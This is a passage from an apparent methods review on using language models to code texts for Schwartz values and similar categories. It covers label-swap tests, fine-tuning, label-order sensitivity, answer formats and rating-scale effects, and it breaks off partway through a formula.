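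The larger model did better in a milder version of the test, in which only two labels swapped definitions. For the Pakistani reports, these were assassination and terrorism, the correct codes for about half of the texts. A coder that ignored the swap would get nearly all of that half wrong and could hardly score much above 0.5. Mistral-7B scored 0.26. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.55, down from 0.71 with the normal codebook, so it probably followed the swapped definitions for a fair number of texts. Some of the failure in the full test may therefore come from keeping track of a dozen or more unfamiliar pairings at once.

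### Fine-tuning on coded texts

When a model codes poorly from a codebook, researchers can fine-tune it by training it further on correctly coded texts. Halterman and Keith did this with Mistral-7B, and its weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports rose from 0.53 to 0.82. The model appears to have learned to use the codebook.

The swap test suggests that fine-tuning generally does not make models follow the definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and tested the six resulting models on the same ten rearrangements as before. All six became more accurate under the normal codebook, but they also became more likely to keep the original label under a rearranged one. This increase ranged from 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points and appeared in all 60 pairs of model and rearrangement. Definition adherence fell by three to four points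 for both models on the protest dataset and showed no clear change in three of the other four cases. It rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by two points.

This makes sense, because the training rewarded the models for reproducing how human coders had used those labels and gave them no practice at following a changed codebook. That may not matter for a project that keeps its codebook. But if a team fine-tunes a model on existing value codes and later narrows its definition of Tradition, editing the prompt may not be enough to change the codes. In the same study, relabelling the worked examples in the prompt to match the new definitions had a much larger effect.

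### Neutral names and missing definitions

Halterman and Keith also replaced the category names in the Pakistan codebook with labels such as "LABEL_1", which have no meaning that could conflict with the definitions, and left the definitions unchanged. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both coded less accurately than with the original names, as they also did when the original names were swapped among the definitions. Some of their accuracy must therefore have come from the names.

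He and colleagues ran both tests on their codebook for political events and averaged the results over the same four small models and 312 of the examples.

| Codebook | Accuracy, normal names | Weighted F1, neutral names | Weighted F1, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |

The models still coded fairly well with neutral names. They must have used the rest of the codebook, since a prompt with worked examples but no full definitions scored only 0.152 under neutral names. So even small models can work from definitions when the labels mean nothing, but they have trouble when a familiar name conflicts with its definition. The enriched codebook, which had improved accuracy under the normal names, did slightly worse than the compact one in both tests.

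Halterman and Keith also ran a test that left the category names unchanged. They added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses elephants, and they added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A coder should reject the category only when both the rule and the sentence are present. To pass, a model had to be right in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, and both models did poorly. The elephant rule is artificial, but it has the same form as ordinary exclusion rules such as "this category excludes education", which the manifesto codebook attaches to its welfare category. Mistral-7B also broke the education rule, by coding a sentence in favour of education funding as welfare.

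They then removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones affected Mistral-7B's performance. Its weighted F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the category names, and 0.20 with the names and their one-sentence definitions, so adding the bare definitions seems to have lowered the score. But both shortened prompts also lacked the closing reminder of how to answer. Removing only that reminder from the full codebook lowered the score to 0.42, so some of the drop from 0.53 may have little to do with how the model interpreted the categories.

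Halterman and Keith read a sample of the model's answers and found cases in which it seemed to match words in the text to label names. It coded one event as a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

### How far the swap can be trusted

A real codebook would not define "Power" as care for one's family. A person given that definition would probably suspect a mistake, and a model that restores the usual pairing of names and definitions may be doing what most users would want. None of the swap experiments here includes human coders, so they don't show how many people would follow the swapped definitions. Mishra and colleagues present the swap as a stress test and point out that it doesn't change the category boundaries. Real codebook revisions usually keep a category's name and move a boundary.

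Newer models seem to handle that kind of change better, as the three tested by Mamaev and colleagues did when the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition of protest began to exclude strikes. But that definition only narrowed the word, and following such a definition is easier than following one that contradicts the word. The models in the swap experiments are older and mostly small, with Llama-3.3-70B the only one above 12 billion parameters. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026, which might well do better.

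A label swap is harder to interpret when the original names remain elsewhere in the prompt. In the tests by He and colleagues, the instruction and some of the definitions still mentioned the original labels, and the swapped prompt kept the original examples of how to answer, so the models received contradictory instructions. He and colleagues accept that the low scores therefore can't isolate the effect of familiar names. The same problem probably affects the Pakistani results of Mishra and colleagues. They left the text of each codebook entry unchanged, and the entry for riots refers by name to violent political demonstrations. This could be one reason so many codes on this dataset matched neither pairing. A boundary rule such as "choose Benevolence over Security" would cause the same problem in a value codebook, so a researcher who swaps labels has to replace the names wherever they occur.

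These objections weaken the claim that models ignore definitions. They have less effect on the more modest claim that accuracy under a normal codebook is poor evidence that a model follows the definitions. The fine-tuning results support that claim on their own.

### Ten value names without definitions

None of the swap experiments used values. The Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues shows how well models can code values from the names alone, since its prompt listed ten value names without definitions. It used 1,000 texts, 100 for each value. The researchers left one of the 21 models, which gave a usable answer to only 58% of the texts, out of their main analysis. The other 20 chose the reference value first in 68.3% of cases and had it among their top three in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose it first in 85.9%.

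When a model's first choice was wrong, its second or third choice was the reference value about two-thirds of the time. In 50.9% of errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. To test whether this was more than chance, allowing for any overuse of certain labels, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers within each model. They kept the number of errors for each value and the number of times the model wrongly used each label. Neighbouring values received only 24.4% of the shuffled errors. Values on opposite sides of the circle received 6.4% of the actual errors, compared with an expected 10.8%. The names were therefore usually enough for a model to find the right part of the circle, but were much less reliable for choosing between neighbouring values.

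Many of the confusions run mostly in one direction.

| First value | Second value | Texts of the first coded as the second (%) | Texts of the second coded as the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5 | 2.9 |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2 | 14.5 |

If two values were simply hard to tell apart, errors should go both ways, as they do for Stimulation and Hedonism. The one-way pattern suggests that the coder is reading one category too broadly and including cases that belong in the other. For Universalism and Benevolence, a possible reason is that "benevolence" in everyday use covers kindness to anybody.

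The other confusions don't fit this account as well. The researchers examined the 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same error, out of six common ones. When the models coded Conformity as Security, they had typically replaced the act of following a rule with the safety that the rule brings. When they coded Tradition as Conformity, they had treated an inherited practice as obedience. They also tended to code Security as Power when they read protective control as domination. These errors look more like mistakes about the motive in the text than about the meaning of a word, though a definition that names the motive might still help.

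Eight of the confusions recurred across models, and all eight remained when the researchers kept only the texts for which both human coders had chosen the reference value. Their frequency varied widely between models. Given the same ten value names, SOLAR-10.7B coded 71% of the Hedonism texts as Stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B coded 66% of the Stimulation texts as Hedonism.

The errors also don't cancel out when the values are added up into Schwartz's broader groups. Conservation values made up 29.9% of the reference labels but 26.9% of the models' codes, and self-transcendence fell from 20.0% to 18.2%. Self-enhancement hardly changed, so openness to change gained almost five percentage points. A study using the models' codes would find more openness to change in the texts than one using the reference labels.

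### What a label-only prompt cannot show

A label-only prompt gives the coder no definition to follow, so the coder's accuracy and errors don't measure how well it follows definitions. When a model codes a Universalism text as Benevolence, it may be applying the everyday meaning of "benevolence", recalling Schwartz's theory imperfectly from its training, or misinterpreting the text despite having the correct meaning of both values.

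Testing more prompts could distinguish these explanations. The researchers could first add Schwartz's definitions. If the share of Universalism texts coded as Benevolence then fell well below 29.5%, the missing definitions would have been part of the problem. If the share stayed the same, they could keep the definitions but replace the names with "Value 1" to "Value 10". If it fell then, that would mean the names had been overriding the definitions. If it still didn't fall, the more likely cause would be the texts, or definitions that don't distinguish the two values clearly enough.

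The reference labels raise a similar problem. Two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, produced them, and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same label to only 23% of the texts that ValueLlama labelled Universalism. The Universalism texts in the test are therefore a selected minority. The human coders mostly supported the labels, but the selection partly reflects how those two models apply the Universalism label.

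### Moral foundations from a label-only prompt

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used the same kind of prompt for Jonathan Haidt's Moral Foundations Theory. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick to act as experts in moral psychology and classify texts "according to Haidt's theory". The prompt listed five pairs of names, such as "care/harm" and "authority/subversion", without defining them, and asked for true or false for each pair. The texts were more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles, which nearly 700 people had already annotated.

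Because those annotators often disagreed, the researchers used a Bayesian model instead of a simple majority vote to set the reference. It jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each text is to express each foundation, giving more weight to reliable annotators. Measured against these estimates, the language models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the cases in which a foundation was present, while the human annotators missed 52.7%. But they reported absent foundations somewhat more often, in 16.1% of cases compared with 10.1% for the humans.

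These are strong results for a prompt without definitions, but they depend on how the reference was built. Each language model was counted as one more annotator, so its own codes helped determine what counted as correct. The news corpus has only about 1.3 human annotations per passage, so the model's codes could have had a large influence there. Some error rates were also high despite the strong averages. Sonnet 4 found care or harm in 35.8% of the tweets that, by the study's estimate, did not express it, compared with 6.9% for the average human annotator. "Care" and "harm" are broad everyday words, and a coder that relies on their ordinary meanings could easily apply the label to too many tweets.

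In one of the study's examples, a Reddit commenter scolds somebody for not having called the police about a stolen cat. None of the human annotators found any moral content in the comment, but Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the comment appeals to the authority of the police. Skorski and Landowska count this as something the humans missed, and in most of the disputed cases they selected, an independent expert sided with the models. But whether advice to call the police expresses the moral value of authority or merely mentions an authority depends on how the value is defined, and the prompt gave Sonnet 4 only its name.

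Human coders would probably have asked about such a case. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) raises the concern that language models let researchers skip this step, so a political scientist who uses one to classify protests may never write a definition. Even a written definition can leave such a question open. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a codebook that sorts statements by whether speakers claim credit, share it or merely describe something. The codebook doesn't specify whether speakers are claiming credit when they describe a good outcome they helped bring about. Two models had trouble with this boundary, and their errors were concentrated in different categories, but neither was disobeying the codebook.

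## Label order and the number of values a coder may choose

A coding prompt has to list the values in some order and set how many the coder may choose. Both decisions can change the codes, even though they don't change what any value means.

Order sensitivity is the share of texts whose code changes when the prompt lists the same categories in a different order. Unlike a new definition, a new order can't justify a new code, because the names, the definitions and the text all stay the same.

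### Reversed and shuffled lists

In the test by He and colleagues on 312 political event examples, reversing the codebook's order changed 21.2% of the codes with the enriched codebook and 25.5% with the compact one. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. In a separate test on 253 texts with only two categories, cooperation and conflict, reversing the enriched codebook still changed 13.6% of the codes.

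This was not visible in the accuracy figures. With the enriched codebook, accuracy was 61.9% in the original order and 62.5% in reverse, so almost as many codes changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. At most about 10% of the codes can have changed in each direction, and any other changes replaced one wrong code with another.

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, borrowed a standard precaution from survey research, shuffling the answers. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 sorted 816 biomedical abstracts by their main contribution: a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Some versions of the prompt assigned the categories different letters, and others reordered the categories but kept their letters. One version asked what the main contribution was *not*. Depending on the version, the smallest model (8 billion parameters) changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its codes.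 The largest (405 billion) changed fewer, but still more than 5% on average.

The flip rate was generally highest for interesting hypotheses, the rarest category, with 62 abstracts. Codes for values that few texts express may also flip more often. Li also used the codes to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. The smallest model's original codes showed no clear difference (p = 0.615). The difference was significant after one reordering of the options (p = 0.010) but not after another (p = 0.594).

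### Why order might matter

One proposed cause is that a language model processes a prompt in sequence, so the first category can affect how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Li argues that information from earlier options therefore accumulates and affects how the model processes later ones. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) similarly attributes order effects to positional embeddings, which encode each word's position. These explanations are plausible, but Li's experiment shows only that the codes change and does not establish that sequential processing is the reason.

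Models may also favour certain positions, or the letters and numbers attached to them. Researchers have tested this by moving the letters separately from the options. According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), one such experiment found that the letter mattered more than the position, and another study found a preference for "A" across 43 models even when the options were shuffled.

Experiments that don't separate a label's position from its number or letter are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT tended to choose labels near the top of the list, according to *On Psychology of AI* (2025). But *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) points out that the labels were always numbered from the top down, so ChatGPT may have preferred low numbers. Letters and numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the models that He and colleagues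 tested answered with category names, and Li's smallest model changed at least 10.5% of its codes even when each category kept its letter.

Different models favour different positions. In five-option multiple-choice questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the fourth or last option, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle options relatively often. One model's preference can also reverse when the answer format changes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, but towards the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. The other models in that study showed mostly small effects.

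Order effects can also be small with ten options. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas. When a given response was chosen, it was in first position up to 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance, but the overall association between position and choice was negligible. These models were choosing answers, not coding texts, so the results apply to value coding only by analogy.

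A long list of categories could lead the coder to neglect some of them. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, suspected this was why their prompts with all 19 values did poorly, because models often make poor use of information in long prompts. They didn't vary the length of the list to test this explanation.

### A fixed order in value coding

The evidence on values comes from studies that kept the labels in a fixed order. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) used one order for all its prompts, and so did Chetvergov and colleagues, whose list of ten values ran from Self-Direction to Universalism. When the order never changes, a model's tendency to choose a value can't be distinguished from a tendency to choose that position in the list.

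In the Russian study, models confused some values in one direction. They tended to code Universalism as Benevolence, Tradition as Conformity, Conformity as Security, and Security as Power. Each wrongly chosen value came one place before the correct one in the list. The models also overused openness to change, whose three values came first, and underused conservation and self-transcendence, whose five values came last. A mild preference for earlier labels would produce all of these patterns.

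Label order would not explain everything. Benevolence was ninth in the list, yet the models recognised it more reliably than any other value, finding 81.8% of its texts. Stimulation and Hedonism were next to each other near the top, and the models confused them in both directions. The researchers' reading of the shared errors also suggests that the models made mistakes about meaning. But because the list followed Schwartz's circle, neighbours on the circle were also neighbours in the prompt, except for the first and last values. Some of the confusion between neighbouring values may therefore come from the layout. Running the same texts with a reversed list would be an easy way to check.

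### Human coders given the same changes

Order effects in models would be less worrying if people reacted to label order in the same way. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested the same prompt changes on five open models and on human coders. The human coders rated the offensiveness of some texts and named the emotion in others. Ten people coded each text under each version of the prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The models answered 100 times per text and version.

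The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of answers under each version with the distribution under the original prompt. The measure is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Task and change | Average of five models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: different conjunction | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 |
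| Offensiveness: finer or coarser set of labels | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Emotion: different conjunction | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Emotion: labels shuffled | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Emotion: labels replaced by synonyms | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The human figures are high throughout, probably because ten answers per text give a noisy distribution. The trivial change of conjunction gives a rough measure of that noise. Reordering the labels changed the human answers little more than the conjunction did, but it clearly had a larger effect on the models' answers. New sets of labels affected both.

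Reversing the order also had a statistically significant effect on people's answers about offensiveness, as did asking for a confidence score. Shuffling the emotions had no significant effect on people's answers. These tasks did not involve values, but the results suggest that changing the contents of a list of values would alter the task for any coder, while reordering it would be a problem mainly for models.

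### One value, several or none

The answer format determines how many values a coder can record. In the reply about turning down the promotion because the user's father needs them, Benevolence is the clearest value, but a coder could also argue for Tradition and Security.

Suppose this reply belongs to an invented collection of 100. Security is the main value in 12 of them and a secondary value in 18, including this one. Another 50 express only other values, and the remaining 20, such as advice on the margins of a CV, express none. The coder interprets each reply the same way throughout, and only the answer format changes.

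| Answer format | Code for the reply about the father | Replies coded Security |
|---|---|---|
| One value or "none" | Benevolence | 12% |
| One value, without "none" | Benevolence | 17% |
| Every value that applies | Benevolence, Tradition, Security | 30% |
| Yes or no for each value | Yes to Benevolence, Tradition and Security | 36% |
| Ranked top three, all counted | Benevolence, Security, Tradition | 45% |

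Without a "none" option, the coder must assign a value to each of the 20 empty replies, and in this example it assigns Security to five of them. If it can name every value that applies, the 18 secondary cases count as well. With a separate question about Security, the coder doesn't have to choose between values, so it also says yes to six replies that have only a faint connection with safety. The ranked format always requires three values, so when a reply expresses only one, the coder must add two more. In this example, it adds Security to 15 replies to fill the ranking.

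In a sample answer published by Chetvergov and colleagues, the model padded its ranking of values for a text that says people should study and gain knowledge on their own. It correctly ranked Self-Direction first, followed by Stimulation and then Benevolence, which has no obvious connection with the text. Ranking is still useful for diagnosing errors. When a model's first choice was wrong but next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle, the model ranked the reference value second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for more distant errors. The models often came close, but this doesn't mean that each text expresses three values.

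The same study shows how often a coder might use "none". While building the test set, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini that option on 43,165 texts that ValueLlama had already labelled. GPT-4.1-mini answered "none" for about 19% of them, ranging from 12.4% of the texts labelled Security to 31.2% of those labelled Stimulation. The researchers kept only texts on which the two models agreed, so they removed all of these. The tested models had no "none" option, but most of the texts that called for it were already gone. If a researcher used the same prompt on ordinary text, those texts would still be included and the model would have to assign them a value.

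### All values at once or one at a time

Mishra and Morren compared two prompt formats in 2024, for the shared task that used the nine-language corpus. One prompt described all 19 values and asked for the single best one, or "NEUTRAL" if none applied. They called this prompt "multi-label", although it allowed only one answer. The other prompt described one value and asked whether the text related to it, so coding a text for all 19 values took 19 questions.

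On validation sentences, asking about one value at a time raised F1 scores (out of 100) from 38 to 57 for GPT-3.5 and from 26 to 70 for Llama 3 70B. These gains are hard to interpret. About half of the sentences selected for each value expressed it, far more than in ordinary text, so a coder that said yes too readily would have had fewer chances to be wrong. Also, when the prompt allowed only one answer, the models were bound to miss any second value in a sentence.

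The advantage did not appear on the official test set. GPT-3.5 scored 23 with separate questions and worked examples, while GPT-4o scored 25 with all the values in one prompt. The models differed as well as the formats, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of format either. Mishra and Morren thought the drop was most likely due to the different mix of values in their validation sentences.

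More recent papers use both approaches but rarely compare them directly for values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) has the coder judge one value at a time and allows "neutral" as an answer, while *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) asks for numerical ratings of all 19 values in one response. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso compared prompts and found that a definition-style prompt worked better than simpler instructions or a question-and-answer style. This supports giving the coder definitions but doesn't show how many values the coder should be allowed to choose.

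Asking a separate question about each category removes the list and therefore its order, which is why Li recommends this method for measuring a model's uncertainty about each category. But order can affect the answers again if the coder answers all the questions in one conversation, where its earlier answers remain visible. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes how to test for this by asking pairs of questions in both orders. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids the problem but requires more calls to the model. GPT-3.5 took three to four hours per value to code Mishra and Morren's test set.

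### Similar agreement, more codes

A coder that may assign several values can assign too many. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers about how an AI system should behave, from people in 75 countries. They used about 50 categories, adapted from a codebook based on Schwartz's theory. One person coded all the answers, a second person coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded all of them for comparison.

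On the shared tenth of the data, the weighted kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model. On the full set, it was 0.51 between the first person and the model. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for the first person and the model, but the model assigned codes "more liberally" and produced systematically higher counts. Their agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the first person had seen the model's codes before she did her own full coding. She thought this had made her more alert to the obedience category.

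A model can agree with a human coder as well as a second human does and still find a value more often than either of them. Suppose one person finds Security in 20 of 100 replies. A second person also finds it in 20, of which 12 are the same, so their kappa is 0.50. A model finds it in 32, including 17 of the first person's 20, so its kappa with the first person is slightly higher, at 0.54, even though its total is 12 replies higher. A study of how common each value is should therefore compare totals as well as agreement.

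Requiring the model to assign exactly one value to each text would have hidden its tendency to assign values liberally. It could still have overused one value, but only by underusing others.

### Randomising and averaging over orders

The simplest precaution against order effects is to shuffle the list of values separately for each text. Over a large collection, no value then benefits from its position in the list, but each individual code still depends partly on the order used for that text.

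The researcher can also code every text under several label orders, which takes more computation, and then either use the most frequent answer or keep the proportions. If the coder chooses Benevolence for the reply about the father under eight orders and Security under two, the reply adds 0.8 to the total for Benevolence and 0.2 to the total for Security. The proportions also show which texts get different codes when the order changes.

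Ten values can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many to test. Ten rotations, each moving the first value to the end, put every value in every position once. But they leave most values next to the same neighbours, which is a drawback if neighbours influence each other. A handful of random orders avoids that. If the values have letters or numbers, the researcher needs to shuffle those separately.

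Reporting how many individual codes changed is also useful, because many changes can cancel out and leave the total stable, as happened with the political codebook. When *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed its answer options, its main rate moved only from 0.570 to 0.584, which is reassuring for a study that needs only that rate.

Averaging can't correct an error that occurs under every order. If a model codes Universalism as Benevolence because it reads "benevolence" too broadly, it will make the same mistake in all ten orders. Averaging also can't turn a forced choice into a record of several values. The split of 0.8 and 0.2 for the reply about the father measures how often the coder chose each value, not how strongly the reply expresses them.

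Discarding the texts whose codes change is even riskier, because it can remove many of the rare cases and leave some mistakes in the data. In Li's study, about half of the correct codes in the rare categories had low reliability. Among the interesting hypotheses, the codes that changed were sometimes more accurate than the ones that stayed the same.

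## Rating scales versus categories

A label shows only which value a text expresses, while a rating can also show how strongly. The reply about turning down a promotion because the user's father needs them might get 5 out of 5 for Benevolence and 2 out of 5 for Tradition, which describes it better than either label would. But the ratings depend on the scale in the prompt, and many studies later convert them into categories, which requires another decision.

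A coder can answer in three forms. A category is a name without a quantity, such as "Tradition" or "none". An ordered rating is one of a few steps, such as 1 to 5, often with a word for each step. Survey researchers call such scales Likert-type, after Rensis Likert, who wrote about measuring attitudes in 1932. The gaps between steps may be unequal. For example, the gap between "not at all" and "slightly" may be larger than the gap between "slightly" and "moderately". A continuous score can be any number in a range, such as 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a score can look more precise than it is, because the coder may not be able to tell a text it scores 0.37 from one at 0.35.

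### Expressing Tradition or supporting it

Scales also differ in what their ends mean. A unipolar scale runs from the absence of something to its strong presence. The question "How strongly does this reply express Tradition?" needs this kind of scale because no answer can be lower than "not at all". A bipolar scale runs between two opposites, with a neutral point in the middle, and is needed for rating whether a reply supports or rejects Tradition.

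Here are four invented replies, three of them to a user who is tired of a weekly family dinner:

| Reply | Expresses Tradition (0 to 4) | Rejects or supports Tradition (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep going; your family has held these dinners for generations." | 4 | +2 |
| "Stop going; a custom is no reason to give up your Sundays." | 4 | −2 |
| "It's a fine custom, but so is having a day to yourself." | 3 | 0 |
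| "Use wider margins on your CV." | 0 | 0 |

The ratings for expression assume a codebook that counts rejecting a value as expressing it, as some codebooks do. On the bipolar scale, a reply that is ambivalent about a custom gets the same 0 as one that has nothing to do with customs. On the unipolar scale, a defence of the dinners and an attack on them both get a 4. A study that needs both relevance and stance can judge them separately, as the Reddit study did.

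### Putting scores on a common range

Researchers who want to compare scores from different scales usually convert them to a range from 0 to 1:

$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

Here $r$ is the rating, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest points of the scale. Suppose one study rates a reply 2 for Tradition on a scale from 1 to 5, and another rates the same reply 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first score becomes (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 and the second 4/10 = 0.40. If both studies call the bottom third of the range "low" and the next third "middle", the reply is low in Tradition in one study and middling in the other. (Dividing each rating by the top of its scale would give 0.40 both times and hide the difference, because the first scale starts at 1.)

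The coder may have made the same judgement both times. If it placed the reply at 0.36, the nearest point would be 2 on the first scale and 4 on the second. Normalised scores share a range, but the same score doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on every scale.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, measured how much scores change when only the scale changes, which they call scale sensitivity. They used 16 scales, covering every combination of three features. Each scale allowed either integers only or any number in the range. It had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and it was either signed, with zero in the middle (such as −5 to +5), or unsigned (such as 0 to 10).

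Five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) used all 16 to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used two prompts, one plain and one with a detailed rubric. Political leaning, sentiment and toxicity are not values, so the results apply to value coding only by analogy.

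The researchers compared only pairs of scales that differ in a single feature, which makes 40 pairs. For two scales $s$ and $t$ and $N$ texts, the average distance a score moves is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|z_{i,s}-z_{i,t}\right|$$

where $z_{i,s}$ is the normalised score of text $i$ on scale $s$. The researchers also divided the range into a low, a middle and a high third and calculated a flip rate, counting a text as changed if it moved to another third.

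| Feature changed | Average movement of the score | Texts in a different third (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2 |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2 |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3 |

One change to the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about one text in five in a different category. The two measures can diverge because whether a text changes category depends on how close its score was to a boundary between thirds, as well as how far the score moved.

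Some change in scores is unavoidable because coarse scales force a coder to round. If texts were spread evenly over the range, rounding to the nearest point of a 3-point scale would move scores by 0.125 on average. Switching between integers and decimals on 3-point scales moved them by 0.146, so rounding could account for most of that change. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by little more than 0.01 and put fewer than 2% of texts in a different third of the range. Scores on that scale in fact moved by 0.078, and between 18.2% and 20.1% of texts changed thirds at every scale length. The models were evidently doing something other than rounding a fixed judgement.

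Part of the difference between formats may come from how the scale points were described. On scales with more than three points, the integer versions also described intermediate steps, with terms such as "slightly" and "strongly", while the continuous versions described only the ends and the middle. Randomness probably contributes too. The three open models ran at settings that allow their answers to vary, and neither measure subtracts the variation from scoring the same text twice on the same scale.

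The 20% average also covers large differences between tasks. Depending on the feature changed, 8% to 10% of the film reviews moved to another third, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity. Most reviews were clearly negative or clearly positive, so fewer were near a boundary. Task explained 58.9% of the variation in category changes, and model only 1.3%. Qwen3.8 27B was the most sensitive model and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the least, but all five were sensitive to every feature, so switching models wouldn't have solved the problem.

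### Why negative numbers changed the toxicity scores

Toxicity is the only unipolar concept of the three, and its ratings changed the most depending on whether the scale included negative numbers. On continuous scales, 12% to 22% of the comments fell in the high third without negative numbers, compared with 47% to 52% with them.

Under the prompt's instructions, a comment without toxicity should get the lowest score, which is −5 on a scale from −5 to +5. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models instead tended to treat 0 as "not toxic". Suppose a model gives a comment a 2 to mean "slightly toxic". On a scale from 0 to 10, this becomes 0.20, which is low. On a scale from −5 to +5, it becomes (2 + 5)/10 = 0.70, which is high. The study would put these two scores in opposite categories, even though the model may have judged the comment the same way both times.

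People also answer differently when a scale includes negative numbers. As Jo and colleagues recount, the survey researcher Norbert Schwarz (not Shalom Schwartz) and his colleagues found in 1991 that respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were identical. Respondents took a low number on the 0-to-10 scale to mean that the attribute was absent, and a negative number to mean that its opposite was present.

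Toxicity is probably the closest of the three tasks to most value coding, because "expresses Tradition" is also unipolar. A scale for "expresses Tradition" should start at 0 for "not expressed", as Jo and colleagues recommend for unipolar concepts. On a signed scale, some models might give −5 to texts that reject Tradition, and others to texts that have nothing to do with it. Negative numbers do suit "supports or rejects Tradition", though the effect on value ratings is untested here.

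### Rubrics and reasoning effort

If scores change with the scale because the concept is vague, explaining the concept more clearly should make the scores more consistent. The rubric divided toxicity, for instance, into hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and the model had to score each before giving an overall score.

Changing the prompt barely affected how sensitive the ratings were to the scale. For every feature of the scale, sensitivity differed by at most 0.007 on either measure, which is less than one percentage point for the category changes. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in how models turn a judgement into a number, and less in how they understand the concept. The rubric also asked for every partial score on the same scale, so a model that misread the scale could misread it several times. A good definition of Tradition is still necessary,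 but it can't be expected to make ratings from different scales comparable.

More reasoning made the results slightly less sensitive to changes in the rating scale. With the three open models at their highest reasoning setting instead of their lowest, shifts in scores were smaller by 0.006 to 0.016, depending on which feature of the scale changed. The share of texts changing category fell by 2.6 percentage points for a change of sign and 1.1 points for a change of format, but showed no clear change for range. For Qwen, the share changing category under a change of range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

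### Scores that bunch at a few numbers

A rating scale with many points allows fine distinctions only if the coder uses many of those points. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked five open models to rate, from 1 to 9, fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding (political posturing) in congressional hearings. The scores tended to bunch at a few numbers, which differed between models. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

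On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, so such a scale may offer little more detail than one with 11 or 21 points. This can happen because some numbers are more common in their training text. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

Bunching is easy to miss if a researcher checks only whether the model puts texts in the right order. Licht and colleagues built reference scores from people's comparisons of pairs of texts. On the advertisements, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B. But the typical error (root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.13 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. Both models ranked the advertisements well by negativity, but only Qwen's scores gave a reasonable idea of how much more negative one advertisement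 was than another.

Scores that bunch around a few numbers may therefore be acceptable in a study that ranks texts by how strongly they express Tradition. They are not acceptable in one that reports an average difference of 0.2 between two assistants, because that difference may depend on which numbers the coder tends to use.

One remedy uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible rating instead of only the most likely rating:

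$$s = \frac{\sum_{k} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k} P(k)}$$

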